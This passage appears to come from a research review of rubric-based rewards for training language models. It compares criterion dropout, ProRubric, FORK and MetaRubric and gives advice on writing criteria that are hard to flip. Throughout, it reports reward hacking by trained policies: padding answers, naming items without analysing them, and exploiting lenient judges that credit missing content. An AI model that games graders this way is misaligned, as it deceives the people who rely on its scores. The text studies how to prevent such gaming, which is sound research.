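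They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score responses to other benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Claude gave over steps 400 to 600 and the best score reached at any point in training without dropout.

| Policy and field | No dropout | 30% left out | 50% left out | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
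| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout usually helped late in training, but it slows the decline without preventing it. The last column is the highest in every row, so stopping at the peak would have produced a better model. The peak score is slightly inflated because it is the best of about 30 noisy measurements. Finding the peak also requires a trustworthy judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, while dropout requires neither and adds no judge calls.

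Exploitation remained common even when training left out some of the criteria. For the 8B science policy, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that Claude rejected on 37.3% of all criteria, and leaving out half the criteria during training lowered this share to 29.5%. In medicine the share fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Claude scored the medical policy slightly lower when training left out 60% of criteria than when it left out none. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which verdicts differ, scored lower still, at 27.0 compared with 28.2.

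Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut when the other is absent. When half the criteria are left out independently, both copies are absent only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so both are absent half the time. It improved Claude's scores further in both fields and at every model size, although most of these comparisons used one run per condition.

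### Grouping criteria that belong together

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, limits how much a response can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. It sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. A model writes one description per group before training, and the judge gives one verdict on each description. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each description also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

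The chest-pain rubric might have one group for recognising the emergency (weights 4 and 3) and one for the wait (weights 2 and 1). A reply that never mentions an ambulance would then score at most 0.3, compared with 0.6 under the weighted sum. But the changed verdict on resting would lower response B's score by 0.3 instead of 0.2.

The researchers scored Qwen3-4B on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

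| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording them, whereas shorter answers recovered almost none. One overall score and partial credit per group did about as well, so strict grouping isn't essential. The gain seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

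After training with ProRubric, the model still scored well below its pre-training-run level on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up points from different groups, and the model's medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before the run. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3 on appropriateness and slightly higher than ProRubric on HealthBench, but it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of a research topic, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

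To test what the weighted sum rewards, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Grouping the original criteria removed the gain from naming an item. ProRubric's failure clauses also took off 5.8 points for recommending a needless high-risk test, whereas the weighted sum had added 0.3.

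Paraphrasing responses without changing their meaning raised the reward by about one point on average under all three schemes. Direct evidence on rewording responses is rare, and this result suggests that paraphrase has little effect on the average score of untrained answers. The average doesn't show how many verdicts flipped, because gains and losses cancel. The result also doesn't cover wording that a policy has learned to exploit.

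### Charging for unneeded content

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORK, a reward that penalises extra content. It combines recall, the usual weighted share of criteria met, with precision, the share of the response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a grader matches them to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so four sentences making the same point get a quarter each. The grader then sets a threshold, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary. The reward is

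$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where P is precision, R is recall, and a β above 1 gives recall more weight. Suppose a ten-sentence reply meets all four chest-pain criteria with one sentence each, and the other six sentences are padding. Its recall is 1.0 and its precision 0.4, so with β = 1 its reward is 0.57. Deleting the padding raises the reward to 1.0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results:

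| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

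The two general criteria were that a response include the necessary content and get its facts right, but just adding them to the rubric barely helped. FORK lost 3.2 points of recall, and raising β to 1.25 recovered them while keeping precision at 49.0. Training with a reward based on overall preference came close to FORK's win rate, but the responses covered less of the rubric. The trade-off was larger in science on ResearchQA, where recall fell from 64.4 to 58.9 as the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%.

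The win rates partly reflect the instructions given to GPT-5.4, which favour concise answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had used the same instructions. With different instructions, the FORK model still won 84.8% of comparisons with the untrained model, so its advantage does not depend on that one prompt.

FORK deals well with false claims that no criterion mentions. The claim that chest pain is harmless once it fades, for example, would lower precision. But FORK defines "necessary" by the rubric, so it can also penalise good advice that the rubric omits, such as telling the father not to drive himself to hospital.

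FORK offers no special protection against flipped verdicts. If the judge does not count "seated and still" as rest and also marks the sentence as unnecessary, an otherwise perfect four-sentence reply drops from 1.0 to 0.77, slightly more than under the weighted sum. FORK also requires many more judgments. With ten sentences and four criteria, the judge has to check 40 possible matches and make ten decisions about facts. When Ryu and colleagues asked their training grader directly which sentences were necessary, its answers correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of three frontier models, so they developed the credit system.

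### Rewriting ambiguous criteria

The reWordBench researchers trained a scorer to give paraphrases equal scores. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, instead rewrote the criteria, after finding that judges often credit content that isn't there. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Vague criteria make this mistake easier. If a rubric says "considers the patient's location", a response can earn credit by noting that guidelines vary by region, even though the rubric's writer wanted it to ask where the patient lives.

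MetaRubric alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. After each training stage, a model reads some of the policy's responses and rewrites one unclear criterion, for example as "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept the revision only if it makes the judge agree more with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review confirms that the requirement is the same. During training on HealthBench, 45.2% of the criteria changed at least once, and the average criterion length rose from 40.8 to 46.3 words.

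Besides changing the wording, the method gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails. For each criterion, it gives three marks, for whether the response meets the requirement, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and uses the lowest as the score. It also trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, and rewards responses from which a small model can answer factual questions.

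| Training method | PubMedQA, 4B | PubMedQA, 8B | HealthBench-Hard, 4B | HealthBench-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 72.4% | 70.0% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Dr. GRPO, fixed rubric | 76.6% | 76.4% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| MetaRubric | 78.4% | 76.8% | 13.0% | 10.3% |

MetaRubric clearly beat ordinary GRPO, but Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, achieved most of that gain without changing the rubric. With only one training run per condition, the remaining differences, at most 1.8 points, could be due to chance.

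The evidence that the wording itself helps is weaker still. When Fan and Yoon trained a new 4B policy with the final rubric alone, it scored 9.0% on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8% and below the 10.6% from ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that each revision helps with the errors the policy makes at that stage, so the final rubric may suit a policy late in training better than one at the start. Freezing both the wording and the weights within the full method lowered the score by 3.2 points, which fits that explanation. They did not measure whether the revisions reduced flips.

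A reference panel can also approve a revision that makes a criterion clearer but wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote rubric clauses on which five judges had disagreed, using the judges' explanations and no human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before. MetaRubric uses its reference panel as an outside check on the training judge, but people would have to check the panel itself.

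### Writing criteria that are hard to flip

A criterion is easiest to judge consistently when it has one requirement, states what counts as meeting it, and leaves the judge nothing to infer. Raghavendra and colleagues attributed their low rate of split verdicts to self-contained items that each test one thing. The examples here apply these rules to the chest-pain question.

| Easy to flip | Harder to flip |
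|---|---|
| Advises rest and loosened clothing | Two criteria, one for rest and one for clothing |
| Gives the correct emergency number | Tells the user to call 119 |
| Describes the warning signs clearly | Names at least two of sweating, breathlessness and pain spreading to the arm |
| Deals with the need for an ambulance | Tells the user to call an ambulance now; mentioning one in passing does not count |

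Splitting the first criterion prevents a response from getting full credit for meeting only half of it, which was the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found. The second change follows Shen and colleagues' rule that a criterion should contain the answer, so "mentions the capital city of Canada" needs the word "Ottawa". This matters most when the missing knowledge is unusual. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that judges and human experts disagreed systematically on criteria that relied on unstated cultural knowledge.

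The third change follows *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which lists nine rubric faults developed from 255 expert annotations. Its rules allow a word such as "clear" if the rubric explains it, for instance by counting a passage as clear when it defines the term and gives an example.

Minor criteria need as much care as important ones. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,793 verdicts about research reports. The two judges agreed on 74.2% of "nice-to-have" criteria and about 81% of more important ones. When responses differ only on a minor criterion, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives that criterion the same influence as a major one. Leaving out an optional item that judges can't apply consistently may therefore be better than giving it a low weight.

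Shen and colleagues also suggest writing rubrics so that the model fails about half the items. This avoids criteria that every response meets, which have no effect on the advantages. But a pass rate near half can mean that half the responses clearly meet the criterion or that all of them are borderline, and only repeated judging can tell these cases apart. Roy and colleagues propose an audit that includes repeated judging and tests whether a judge predicts preferences better with the rubric than without it.

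Asking a model to find faults in a rubric is less reliable. Aich and colleagues added known faults to expert-written rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right fault, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified 75.0% of the added faults, but it had the original rubric for comparison. The study did not test whether correcting such faults makes verdicts more consistent.

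### What strictness costs

The surest way to stop a verdict from flipping is to require particular words. A criterion that requires the phrase "sit down and rest" would give the same verdict every time, but it would always fail "keep him seated and still", replacing an occasional error with a systematic one. The policy would also learn to include the phrase, which is harmless unless some patients need different advice.

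Aich and colleagues call such a criterion rigid when the prompt does not ask for the restriction. In their example of a sound rubric, for a program that reads data files, the criterion is whether the program works, and no software library is specified. For the chest-pain question, a criterion could require the response to "tell the user to keep the patient from exerting himself until help arrives, in any words". This accepts both phrasings, but the judge must still decide what counts as exertion.

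Listing the acceptable answers in a rubric item works when the list is complete. For example, Shen and colleagues recommend naming all three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics and accepting any of them. For medical advice or an essay, a list will omit some good answers, and the judge will either reject them consistently or have to infer whether they are close enough to a listed answer.

Splitting a criterion into small requirements makes each one easier to judge, but often also easier to satisfy with a brief mention. The weighted sum in the ProRubric experiments gave high rewards for such mentions.
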